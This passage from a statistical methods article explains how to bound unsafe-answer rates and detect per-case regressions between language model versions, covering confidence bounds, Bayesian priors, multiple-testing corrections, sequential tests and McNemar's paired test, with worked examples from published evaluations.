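A case may still have a substantial unsafe rate even if all K of its sampled answers are safe. A case with unsafe rate q gives K safe answers in a row with probability (1 − q)^K. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/K) on the unsafe rate.

| Safe answers, with none unsafe | Upper bound on the unsafe rate |
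|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at 31% for ten safe answers.

For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/K. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, so that they would not take a run of operations without complications as proof that complications never happen. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a language model refuse every time can wrongly conclude that it never complies.

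If a few answers were unsafe, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives the same values as the table when no answers were unsafe. With one unsafe answer in 100, the bound is 4.7%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to sampled answers to a single prompt, to calculate an upper bound on how often a model leaks information it should have forgotten.

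The answers must all be to the same case. Ten safe answers to each of 30 cases also total 300, but they show only that the average unsafe rate is probably below 1%. One of the 30 cases could still have a rate of 26%.

Finding no unsafe answers from either version is weak evidence that a case hasn't changed. If an update raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 20%, both versions would give ten safe answers out of ten about 11% of the time. Kaur points out that bounding one model's rate is easier than comparing two. Bounding a rate at 1% takes 299 trials, all safe, which is less than a tenth of the number needed per model to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

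### Where to spend the answers

Repeated answers are needed to find changed cases, but they make the average score only a little more precise. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times for each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems of the same kind by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems happened to be in the test.

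Evaluators who want a better average should usually add new cases, but finding out which cases changed requires repeating the existing ones. Treating all the answers as one large sample doesn't help with either goal. When Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 495 runs, the confidence interval was about half the correct width for generalizing to new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems tested.

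Most cases give the same answer every time, so sampling them all equally seems wasteful. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating the number of prompts on which the model's probability of behaving as desired exceeds a chosen threshold. After each answer, the method picks the next prompt by finding where another answer should most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

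The method was tested on GPT-4o-mini with 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection. To count the prompts that the model refused more than 95% of the time, the method needed almost as many answers as equal sampling. The model refused most of the prompts nearly every time, but confirming that a refusal rate exceeds 95% takes many answers per prompt. With thresholds of 80% or lower, a few answers were enough to classify the easy prompts, and the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers than equal sampling.

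Kher and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems, taking the same number of answers from each on every prompt it selects. In a simulation with an average of only half an answer per prompt from each system, it identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal sampling. The simulation measured how often the method identified the better system overall, so it doesn't show how well the method finds regressions on individual prompts.

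Adaptive sampling makes false alarms more likely with Fisher's test. If an evaluator keeps adding answers until p falls below 0.05, each check is another chance for a false alarm. The evaluator should either fix K before starting or use a method designed for early stopping. Kher and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which updates the estimate after each answer and remains valid under adaptive sampling if its statistical model is right.

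### Borrowing strength from other cases

Kher and colleagues' method relies on a beta-binomial model. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator describes the plausible values of a case's unsafe rate with a beta distribution, called the prior. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a unsafe and b safe answers already seen. If u of K real answers are then unsafe, the updated distribution has parameters a + u and b + K − u, and the estimated unsafe rate is

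(a + u) / (a + b + K).

Kher and colleagues give each prompt an independent prior, so the answers to one prompt don't affect the estimate for another. They leave sharing information between prompts, which statisticians call borrowing strength, to future work. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) shares information between problems in a study of mathematical reasoning. For each model, it chooses the single pair of values for a and b that makes the results on all 57 problems most probable, then updates this common prior with each problem's own results.

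Suppose an evaluator fits a common prior to a safety suite and gets a = 0.1 and b = 4.9. The prior has an average unsafe rate of 2% and carries as much weight as five answers. If a case has no unsafe answers in ten, its estimated unsafe rate is 0.7%, and the 95% upper bound is about 4%, compared with 26% without the prior.

The much lower bound comes mostly from the other cases, so it is reliable only if this case resembles them. A case with a true unsafe rate of 20% will give ten safe answers in a row 11% of the time, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that its rate was probably below 4%.

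The model also shrinks high estimates towards the average. With four unsafe answers in ten, the estimated rate is 27% instead of 40%. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes the estimate too low for a case that the update broke, and safety evaluators are often looking for these unusual cases. The effect shrinks with more data, so with 16 unsafe answers in 40, the estimate is 36%.

The fitted prior can be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues found that their beta-binomial fit was sensitive because so many problems always passed or always failed. Most safety suites have a similar pattern.

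The problem remains even with a prior meant to contain no information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting results when an event has never occurred. After ten safe answers, a uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives an estimated unsafe-answer rate of 8.3% and an upper bound of 24%, while the equally standard Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) gives 4.5% and 17%. The paper recommends using the information one has and being open about it.

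Comparing two versions also requires deciding whether they should share a prior. Psychologists face the same choice when they test people before and after treatment. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, point out that using one prior for both occasions assumes the group as a whole has not changed. In their simulations, a separate prior for the second occasion generally improved control of false alarms and power to detect real changes, but slightly biased the estimates for people who had not changed. With language models, if a new version is worse on most cases, a separate prior would make an unchanged case look slightly worse too.

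### The Reliable Change Index

The index that Chalmers and Campbell extend is a standard tool of clinical psychology. Jacobson and Truax introduced it in 1991 to determine whether an individual patient had changed by more than measurement error could explain. Applied to a test question, it is

RCI = (p₁ − p₀) / √(SE₀² + SE₁²),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, and SE₀ and SE₁ are the standard errors of measurement. If nothing has changed, the index should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so anything outside that range counts as a reliable change.

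Cacioli used this index to compare Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in the study that provided the error rates for single runs at the start. Cacioli put the same 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to both models and to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, taking ten answers per question from each.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
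| Questions classed as reliably changed | 21% | 28% |
| Median size of change | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The losses fell in different subjects, physics for Llama and law for Qwen.

These figures measure ability, not safety. The method would be attractive for safety tests because it takes little compute and is easy to calculate, but it has a serious weakness.

### One error for every question

Cacioli uses a single pooled standard error for all the questions, 0.058 for Llama 3, but the real error varies by question. With ten answers, the standard error of a share p of correct answers is √(p(1 − p)/10), which is zero for a question the model always gets right and 0.158 for one it gets right half the time. The model was always right or always wrong on more than half of the questions, and these pull the pooled error far below the true error of a mid-range question.

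If both versions have an error of 0.058, the threshold for a reliable change is 1.96 × √2 × 0.058, or 0.16. A difference of two correct answers in ten exceeds it. But if a model gets a question right half the time and nothing changes, two sets of ten answers differ by two or more correct answers about 50% of the time. Even with a 10% success rate, this happens 24% of the time. Fisher's test requires a difference of at least five correct answers in ten.

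In psychology, Chalmers and Campbell describe earlier simulations in which using a constant error produced too many false changes in the middle of the scale and missed real ones at the ends. In *Using Item Response Theory to Identify Responders to Treatment*, Hays, Spritzer and Reise (2021) compared two questionnaires, completed three months apart, from 1,834 patients with chronic back or neck pain. With one fixed error for everyone, 173 patients had significantly worse physical functioning and 236 had significantly better. With a separate error for each patient's pattern of answers, only 27% of the 173 and 38% of the 236 still counted as changed.

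Calculating each question's error from its own answers would fail when a version's answers are all safe or all unsafe, because its estimated error would be zero. For example, if one version gave three unsafe answers out of ten and the other gave none, the index would be 2.07 and the change would count as reliable, although Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21.

### Which of Cacioli's findings survive

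Cacioli also gives two different counts of changed Llama questions, 426 in one place and 591 in another. The first matches the headline figure of 21%, while the second would be 30%.

The abstract also misstates a single-run result. It reports that greedy runs falsely flagged 25% of unchanged questions, but 25% is the share of flags that were false. The 83 false flags are about 5% of the roughly 1,575 unchanged questions. An evaluator planning a test needs to distinguish the two rates, because the share of flags that are false depends on how many questions really changed.

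The finding that greedy runs missed 179 of 425 changed questions probably overstates how often they miss real changes. With such a low threshold, some of the 425 must be unchanged questions whose ten answers differed by chance. When a greedy run correctly showed no change on one of these, Cacioli counted it as a miss.

Cacioli also reports a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to show what chance alone would produce. The test seems to treat every change as real and check only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, so it doesn't appear to address false changes. Its cut-offs are 229 improvements for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Tossing a coin for the direction of each change (426 for Llama and 560 for Qwen) gives almost exactly these values as the upper 5% limits.

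Similar caution applies to the reported tendency for scores to rise on difficult questions and fall on easy ones. If the old version scored nine out of ten on a question partly by luck, it will tend to score lower when retested. Scores near the top also have more room to fall than to rise. Both effects would produce some of this pattern without any update, although they would not explain very large shifts.

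The central finding that many individual questions changed under both updates still holds, because so many of the shifts were very large, but 21% and 28% are not reliable estimates of how many changed. The median change for Llama was 0.50, so at least 213 questions moved by five or more answers out of ten. Even if all 2,000 questions had been unchanged and had a 50% success rate, the noisiest possible case, chance would have produced only about 83 such shifts. For Qwen, at least 280 questions moved by nine or more answers, and chance would almost never produce even one shift that large.

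A safety evaluator should still not use the pooled error, because it works even worse when nearly every case is safe. In the earlier suite of 1,000 cases, 900 never fail, 80 fail 10% of the time and 20 fail half the time. With ten answers per case, the pooled error is 0.035 and the threshold for a reliable change is just under 0.10, so one extra unsafe answer in ten would count as a regression. Comparing two sets of answers from the same version would flag about 71 cases as reliably changed. Fisher's test, applied to each case separately, would flag fewer than one on average.

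## How can a whole test suite be searched without false alarms?

An evaluator who tests every case in a suite separately will get false alarms even if each test is fairly reliable. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an unchanged case, 1,000 unchanged cases would produce 50 false alarms on average. An update that broke five cases would leave the evaluator with about 55 flags.

Fisher's test is more cautious than this, and with ten answers per version it would flag fewer than one unchanged case in the 1,000-case suite. But it would flag more unchanged cases in a suite where many cases have intermediate unsafe rates, and it becomes less cautious as the number of answers grows. A large search therefore needs a rule that limits false alarms across the whole suite.

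### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 cases, 0.05 becomes 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the suite to at most 5%, even if the results of different cases are related.

The correction makes real changes much harder to detect. With ten answers per version, only a complete reversal passes, from no unsafe answers to ten (p = 0.00001). Nine unsafe answers against none gives p = 0.00012, which is too high. With 20 answers per version, 12 unsafe answers against none would pass, and with 40, 14 against none would pass.

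An evaluator using Fisher's test can make the correction less strict by leaving out cases where neither version gave an unsafe answer, since those cases can't produce a false alarm. If the update completely reversed five cases, about 95 of the 1,000 would remain in the count, and a case with nine unsafe answers from one version and none from the other would be significant. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents after changes, uses Holm's version of the correction, which here would divide 0.05 by 1,000 for the smallest p-value, by 999 for the next, and so on. Holm's version gives the same guarantee, but with this many cases it adds very little power.

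Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the less strict goal of limiting the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. The evaluator sorts the p-values of all m cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values.

Their example is a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Three differences met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The new procedure also accepted a fourth, lower mortality, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.013.

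In a suite of 1,000 cases, a single case with nine unsafe answers against none (p = 0.00012) would still not be significant, but three such cases would be, because 0.00012 is below 0.05 × 3/1,000. A case with weaker evidence, such as five unsafe answers against none (p = 0.033), would be significant only if about 650 other cases had p-values at least as low.

The guarantee is an average over many repetitions of the whole search, and it does not show which flags are false. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of training models not to flatter users, makes this point about its own results. 77 of its 166 tests passed at a 5% false discovery rate, so up to about four might be expected to be false. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. A positive relation is plausible in a safety suite because variants of one jailbreak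 tend to succeed or fail together.

The choice of method depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for screening, where a few false leads only add work to the next stage. They consider it important to limit the chance of even one false alarm when a single error would make the overall conclusion wrong. If a single severe regression would block a release, the evaluator should use Bonferroni or Holm for that decision.

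### Screening once and confirming with fresh answers

Screening the whole suite with single answers and repeating only the cases that flip takes fewer answers than repeating every case. Suppose again that the update completely reverses five cases. The evaluator takes one answer per case from each version and flags every case that flips from safe to unsafe. The evaluator then draws one new answer from each version for each flagged case and keeps the cases that flip again.

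| | Cases tested | Answers drawn | False flips left | True reversals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1,000 | 2,000 | 12.2 | 5 |
| Second pass | 17 | 34 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Third pass | 7 | 14 | 0.4 | 5 |

A case whose unsafe rate q has not changed flips again with probability q(1 − q), so about 2 of the 12 false flips repeat in the second pass, while all five true reversals do. Three passes take about 2,050 answers, whereas collecting ten answers per version on every case takes 20,000. About two-thirds of the false flips that repeat come from cases with an unsafe rate of 50%. A developer may want to fix these cases even though they are not regressions.

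For a formal test, the evaluator can draw ten fresh answers from each version for each of the 17 flagged cases, 340 in total. Because the fresh answers played no part in the flagging, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only 17 tests instead of 1,000. The first pass also fixed the direction to test in each case, so a one-sided test is legitimate. A case with seven unsafe answers from the version flagged as worse and none from the other (p = 0.0015) would then be significant. People should still check the confirmed cases for judge errors.

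Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar split in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). Their AI agents searched other models for patterns of behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, an average of at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false, as estimated from 100 new queries per pattern. The researchers then spent half the queries on finding candidate patterns and the other half on testing them. This brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but the agents found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries.

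### Why flagged cases look worse than they are

In a single run, every flagged case seems to go from 0% to 100% unsafe. But only five of the 17 flagged cases really rose by 100 percentage points, and the other 12 did not change, so the true average rise is about 29 points. Fresh answers would show an average close to that. This drop is called regression to the mean, and it happens because extreme results are usually due partly to luck, which does not carry over to new answers.

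Taking more answers reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. If the evaluator takes ten answers per version and selects the cases where the new version gave at least three more unsafe answers, two or three of the suite's 20 unchanged cases with a 50% unsafe rate would qualify. Their unsafe rates would appear to rise by an average of 37 percentage points. Ten fresh answers from each version on the same cases would show no rise on average.

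Selecting only significant results also exaggerates real regressions. With ten answers per version, Fisher's test needs at least five unsafe answers from the new version against none from the old, so on the rare occasions when it detects a true rise from 0% to 20%, the observed rise is to at least 50%. Benjamini and Hochberg cite a review of medical journals that found that reports similarly exaggerated treatment differences because researchers ignored how many comparisons they had made.

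Evaluators should therefore not estimate a case's change from the answers that selected it. Reusing those answers also makes the p-value too low. With four answers per version, only a complete switch from safe to unsafe is significant. A case with an unchanged 50% unsafe rate has a 1 in 256 chance of showing such a switch, but the chance rises to 1 in 64 if the evaluator reuses the pair of answers that flagged the case and adds only three new pairs.

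### What the screen misses

A single pair of answers reveals a rise from 0% to 20% one time in five. If the evaluator also requires a fresh pair to show the same flip, the search detects only one such regression in 25. If an update raised 50 cases from 0% to 20%, the search would find about two of them.

The evaluator is less likely to miss a real reversal among the flagged cases if they draw more fresh answers. With 60 per version, a one-sided test corrected for the number of flagged cases would confirm a rise in the unsafe-answer rate to 20% nearly nine times in ten. To find reversals that the first pass didn't flag, the evaluator needs more answers in that pass. In the table below, a case is flagged if the new version gave more unsafe answers than the old one.

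| First-pass answers per version | Total answers | False flags | Flags a rise from 0% to 5% | Flags a rise from 0% to 20% | Flags a rise from 10% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 12 | 5% | 20% | 54% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 29 | 23% | 67% | 94% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 36 | 40% | 89% | 99% |

The number of false flags grows much more slowly than the number of answers. Most of the extra answers come from repeating cases that never fail.

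### Spending a fixed budget

For a precise average, it is still better to spend the budget on new cases than on repeated answers. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows mathematically that one answer per prompt is best when the total number of answers is fixed and new prompts are free. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same pattern on a knowledge test, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the budget on more questions and then on alternative wordings.

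New questions eventually run out, and combining them with repeats can then work better. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,100 answers between new programming tasks and repeats. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Spreading the same number of answers over more cases can also reveal more regressions. Suppose an update raises the unsafe rate from 0% to 20% on one case in 200. With 20,000 answers, an evaluator could test each version once on 10,000 cases and flag about 10 of the 50 regressions, or test each version ten times on 1,000 cases and flag four or five of the five regressions. But in the larger suite, a safe result on any one case is only weak evidence that the case has not regressed. The larger suite also produces about 120 false flags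 instead of 36, and someone has to write the extra 9,000 cases.

Another option is to collect extra answers only where the results are unclear. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes taking a few answers to every question, then dividing the rest in proportion to how much each question's results varied. This works well for estimating an average but badly for finding rare failures. If a case's first three answers are all safe, its estimated variation is zero and it gets no more answers. This would happen about half the time to a case with a 20% unsafe rate.

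*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. In nine tests on about 200 items each, it cut the number of planned answers by 57% to 97% and barely changed the average scores. In the test with the largest reduction, it stopped after 54 answers, leaving at least 146 items untested. An average score can be estimated from a subset of items, but a search for regressions has to test every case.

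Sequential testing can reduce the number of answers needed per case without skipping any cases. Bhardwaj adapts Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence after every answer. Suppose the old version's unsafe rate on a case is known to be at most 2%, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 30%. Each unsafe answer from the new version multiplies the evidence for a regression by 0.30/0.02, or 15. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71.

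If the evaluator accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a rise in the unsafe rate to 30%, sampling stops when the product reaches 950 or falls to 0.05. Three unsafe answers in a row would flag the case, and nine safe ones in a row would clear it. After one unsafe answer, clearing the case would take 17 safe ones. If the budget runs out first, the result is inconclusive, which Bhardwaj treats as a separate verdict instead of a pass. Clearing a case rules out only a large rise, since a version with a 10% unsafe rate would give nine safe answers in a row 39% of the time.

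The product in this test is an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares an e-value to the winnings from betting against the claim that nothing changed, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change, and the error guarantee holds however often the evaluator checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 cases below 5%, the evaluator can flag a case when its e-value reaches 1,000/0.05, or 20,000, which would take only four unsafe answers in a row.

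That is far fewer than Fisher's test needs, but only because the example assumes a known limit on the old version's unsafe rate. If both versions need sampling, each should be sampled the same number of times on each case. Kher and colleagues point out that allocating answers to each system separately can itself create an apparent difference.

Cases where a single unsafe answer could do serious harm deserve extra sampling even if the early answers look safe. In capability tests, Pilditch's tool treats the uncertainty as five times larger when the measured success rate is below 1%, so it collects more answers before stopping. A safety evaluator could apply the same rule to rare unsafe answers.

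With 20,000 answers for the 1,000-case suite, an evaluator might combine these methods as follows:

| Step | Answers |
|---|---|
| Five answers per version on every case | 10,000 |
| 60 fresh answers per version on about 34 flagged cases | 4,100 |
| 160 answers per version on 18 severe cases chosen in advance | 5,800 |

This plan would find and confirm a rise from 0% to 20% on an ordinary case more than half the time. Collecting ten answers per version on every case would use the same total number of answers, but Fisher's test would then detect that rise only 3% of the time, even without correcting for multiple tests. On each severe case, the plan would have about 80% power to detect a rise from 0% to 5%, before any correction for testing 18 cases.

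### Predicting which cases will regress

The evaluator could sample even fewer answers by predicting which cases are likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tested whether information from inside the models could do this. They studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 to 3.1, Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth update, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new model was much stronger. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, but none for safety.

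One kind of signal was the new version's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The others compared the two versions, for instance by how much more likely the new one was than the old one to produce a given answer. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen question that did not flip, so guessing would score 0.5.

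No signal was best on every kind of task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro among questions the old version answered correctly. Across all questions, its score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, partly because models are also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. Comparisons between versions helped most often in programming and harder mathematics, but even there the results depended on the update. Combining several of these comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

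Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they report, by 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems.

The labels also don't separate large regressions from small shifts. They come from one greedy answer per version, so a small shift between two nearly tied options can count as a negative flip. Low confidence often indicates such a near-tie, so confidence may succeed partly by predicting small shifts rather than large regressions. An evaluator with access to the models' probabilities could still use signals like confidence to choose which cases get extra answers, but should rely on those new answers to decide whether a case has regressed.

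## What do paired tests of two versions show, and what do they miss?

Repeated answers to each case show which cases regressed. A single paired test across all the cases compares the two versions' labels on each case and shows only whether the new version is worse on average, but it takes far fewer answers.

### McNemar's test

The standard paired test for yes-or-no labels is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, the cases whose label differs between the two versions. Suppose b cases went from safe to unsafe and c went from unsafe to safe. If the update changed nothing, each discordant pair was equally likely to go either way, so the exact p-value is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

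If six cases flipped and all became unsafe, p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. If only five flipped, all to unsafe, p = 0.063, so fewer than six flipped cases cannot give a result significant at the 0.05 level, however large the suite.

For larger counts, the evaluator can use the normal approximation

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

where a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 means that p is below 0.05. Wang derives the same expression from the sign test, which asks how often one model beats the other when they differ.

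Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, used McNemar's test to compare two settings of the same model, not two versions. They gave eleven models harmful requests about images, once without tools and once with tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. Of the 4,016 requests in the HoliSafe benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 only without tools and 96 only with them, which gives z = 132/√324 = 7.3 and an exact p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹³.

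This is very strong evidence that the tools made refusals rarer on average, but it does not show that they caused each of the 228 changes. Some of those outcomes might also have changed between two runs without tools.

The p-value also depends more on how unevenly the discordant pairs split than on how many there are. On a second benchmark, VLSBench, Takehi and colleagues report 428 discordant pairs for Kimi K2.5, split 236 to 192 (p = 0.038), and only 231 for Claude Opus 4.6, split 171 to 60 (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹³).

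### Equal gains and losses

McNemar's test alone misses balanced changes. If b and c are equal, z is zero and p is 1, however many cases reversed. An update that completely reversed 100 cases and completely repaired 100 others would get the same p-value as one that did nothing. The evaluator can detect such a change by comparing b + c with the number of flips in a same-version test.

The test is also weak when only a few cases reverse. In the earlier suite of 1,000 cases, an update that completely reverses five safe ones should produce about 17 flips to unsafe and 12 to safe, which gives z = 0.9 and p = 0.36. The test would need about 12 complete reversals, with no improvements, to have an even chance of reaching significance. To claim that the new version is no worse, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse by less than a margin fixed in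 advance.

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more versions. For three, let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the number of unsafe answers from each version, and M the number of cases on which the three labels were not all the same. Then

Q = [3(G₁² + G₂² + G₃²) − (G₁ + G₂ + G₃)²] / M,

and if the versions do not differ, Q exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. Suppose three versions gave 30, 40 and 55 unsafe answers and their labels differed on 80 cases. Q is then 11.9 and p is 0.003, so at least one version probably differs from the others. To find out which, the evaluator has to run McNemar's test on each pair of versions and correct for the three tests. Gains and losses cancel in Cochran's Q just as they do in McNemar's test.

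### How large the average change was

A p-value does not give the size of a change. The change in the average unsafe rate is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of cases. For Claude Opus 4.6 on HoliSafe, this is 132/4,016, or 3.3 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two labels on case i, so that it is 1 for a change from safe to unsafe, −1 for the opposite and 0 for no change. The paired standard error is

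√(variance of the dᵢ / N).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the paired standard error is 0.45 points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from 2.4 to 4.2 points. An evaluator who treated the two sets of labels as unrelated samples would get a standard error of 0.78 points and would need about three times as many requests to match the paired precision. Pairing helps because the requests that the model is more likely to refuse in one setting tend to be those it is more likely to refuse in the other, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. Miller calls the gain "free" because it takes no extra answers.

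The formula assumes that the cases are independent draws from some larger population. Many test suites break this assumption by including several questions about one text, or one question in several languages. If the evaluator groups related cases into clusters and Sₖ is the sum of dᵢ minus the average difference over all the cases in cluster k, the clustered standard error is

(1/N) × √(S₁² + S₂² + S₃² + …).

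When the differences in a cluster tend to go the same way, their sum is large, which makes the standard error large too. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM, mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
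| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

These ratios are for one model's score, and the ratio for a difference between two versions could be larger or smaller. But safety suites often contain clusters too. If a suite includes 20 rewordings of one jailbreak and an update makes all of them succeed, McNemar's test gives p = 0.000002, even though the update may have opened only one weakness. The evaluator should count the 20 as one cluster before claiming that jailbreaks in general now work more often.

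### These cases, or cases like them

The variance of a score is the sum of the two kinds of noise that Wang distinguishes, data noise from the choice of cases and prediction noise from varying answers:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Averaging K answers per case divides the prediction variance by K but doesn't change the data variance. Pairing reduces the data variance, because the same cases are usually difficult for two similar models.

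Wang illustrates the savings with HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, for two models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

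Combining the two methods helps so much because either one alone leaves a large source of noise in place. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant. If the true difference were that large, the test would detect it only about half the time. Reaching 80% power requires a true difference about 1.4 times as large.

Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging predictions was well worthwhile. Those benchmarks all measured correctness, and the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise could differ in a safety suite where most cases always get safe responses.

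Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. If a developer only wants to know whether the new version handles a fixed list of critical requests worse, other requests are irrelevant and only prediction noise matters. Wang compares this to a driving test whose questions are public. But if the developer wants to claim that the new version refuses harmful requests less often in general, the test cases represent many others, so data noise matters too.

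The two claims need different standard errors, even with the same answers. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of unsafe answers that the old and new versions gave to a case. For a claim about these cases, the standard error is

(1/N) × √(sum over cases of [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (K − 1)).

For a claim about cases like them, dᵢ becomes p₁ − p₀ for case i, and the evaluator uses the paired formula from before.

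Suppose the evaluator takes ten answers per version on each of the 1,000 cases, and the update has changed five cases from always safe to always unsafe. The average unsafe rate rises by 0.5 percentage points. The first standard error is about 0.16 points. The rise is more than three times that, so the new version is clearly worse on these cases. The second standard error is about 0.27 points. The rise is less than twice that, so it doesn't quite establish that the new version is worse on such cases generally. The normal approximation is rough with only five changed cases, but the distinction between the two claims still holds.

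If 20 rewordings of one prompt all became unsafe, they are 20 real changes on a fixed list of prompts. The evaluator needs to treat them as one cluster only when using them to draw conclusions about prompts outside the list.

Data noise also limits how much repeated sampling helps. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable change at 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points.

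Miller advises against lowering the temperature to avoid prediction noise. In one example, a model takes a true-or-false test at a temperature of 1, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. One answer per question has a total variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 is prediction variance and 1/12 is data variance. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, Wang similarly found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

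### Repeated answers are not extra cases

Treating K answers for each of N cases as K × N independent results can make weak evidence look conclusive.

Suppose a suite has 50 cases and the evaluator takes 20 answers per case from each version. The update turns three always-safe cases into always-unsafe ones, repairs one always-unsafe case, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the evaluator pairs up the answers and runs McNemar's test on all 1,000 pairs, 60 pairs go from safe to unsafe (b) and 20 go from unsafe to safe (c), so p is below 0.00001. But only four cases changed, and counting each case once gives b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.63.

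The tiny p-value isn't the right measure for either of the evaluator's questions. The average on these 50 cases almost certainly got worse, because every changed case got the same answer 20 times out of 20. But three losses and one gain are hardly any evidence that the average would also get worse on similar cases. Pooling gives a strength of evidence between these two, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' study of programming problems.

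The remedy is to average within each case first, so that each case contributes one difference, dᵢ. The evaluator can then calculate the paired standard error from the N differences. Miller considers this enough for most evaluations with many questions.

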